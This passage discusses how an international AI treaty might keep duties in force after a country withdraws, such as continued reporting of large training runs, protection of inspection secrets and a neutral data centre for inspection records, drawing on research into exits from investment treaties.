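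Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after a country ends them. An AI treaty could similarly require a country that left to keep reporting its large training runs for a year, and never to use secrets it had learned through inspections. The reports would help its former partner decide how fast to resume training. However, Wu (2024) examined 473 investment treaties involving 112 countries and found that countries ranking higher on performance indicators were more likely to end a treaty alone when its continuing duties posed a longer-term threat to investment relations. Wu suggests that some countries use exit as leverage in bargaining.

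Continuing duties are also hard to enforce, because a government willing to abandon a cap may ignore them too. They would work best where the information or equipment was already outside the leaving country's control. For example, the neutral data centre that some researchers propose could hold encrypted inspection records and delete them when a member left. That would better protect a country's secrets after a withdrawal, but the centre would take years to build and would not slow a rival's next training run.
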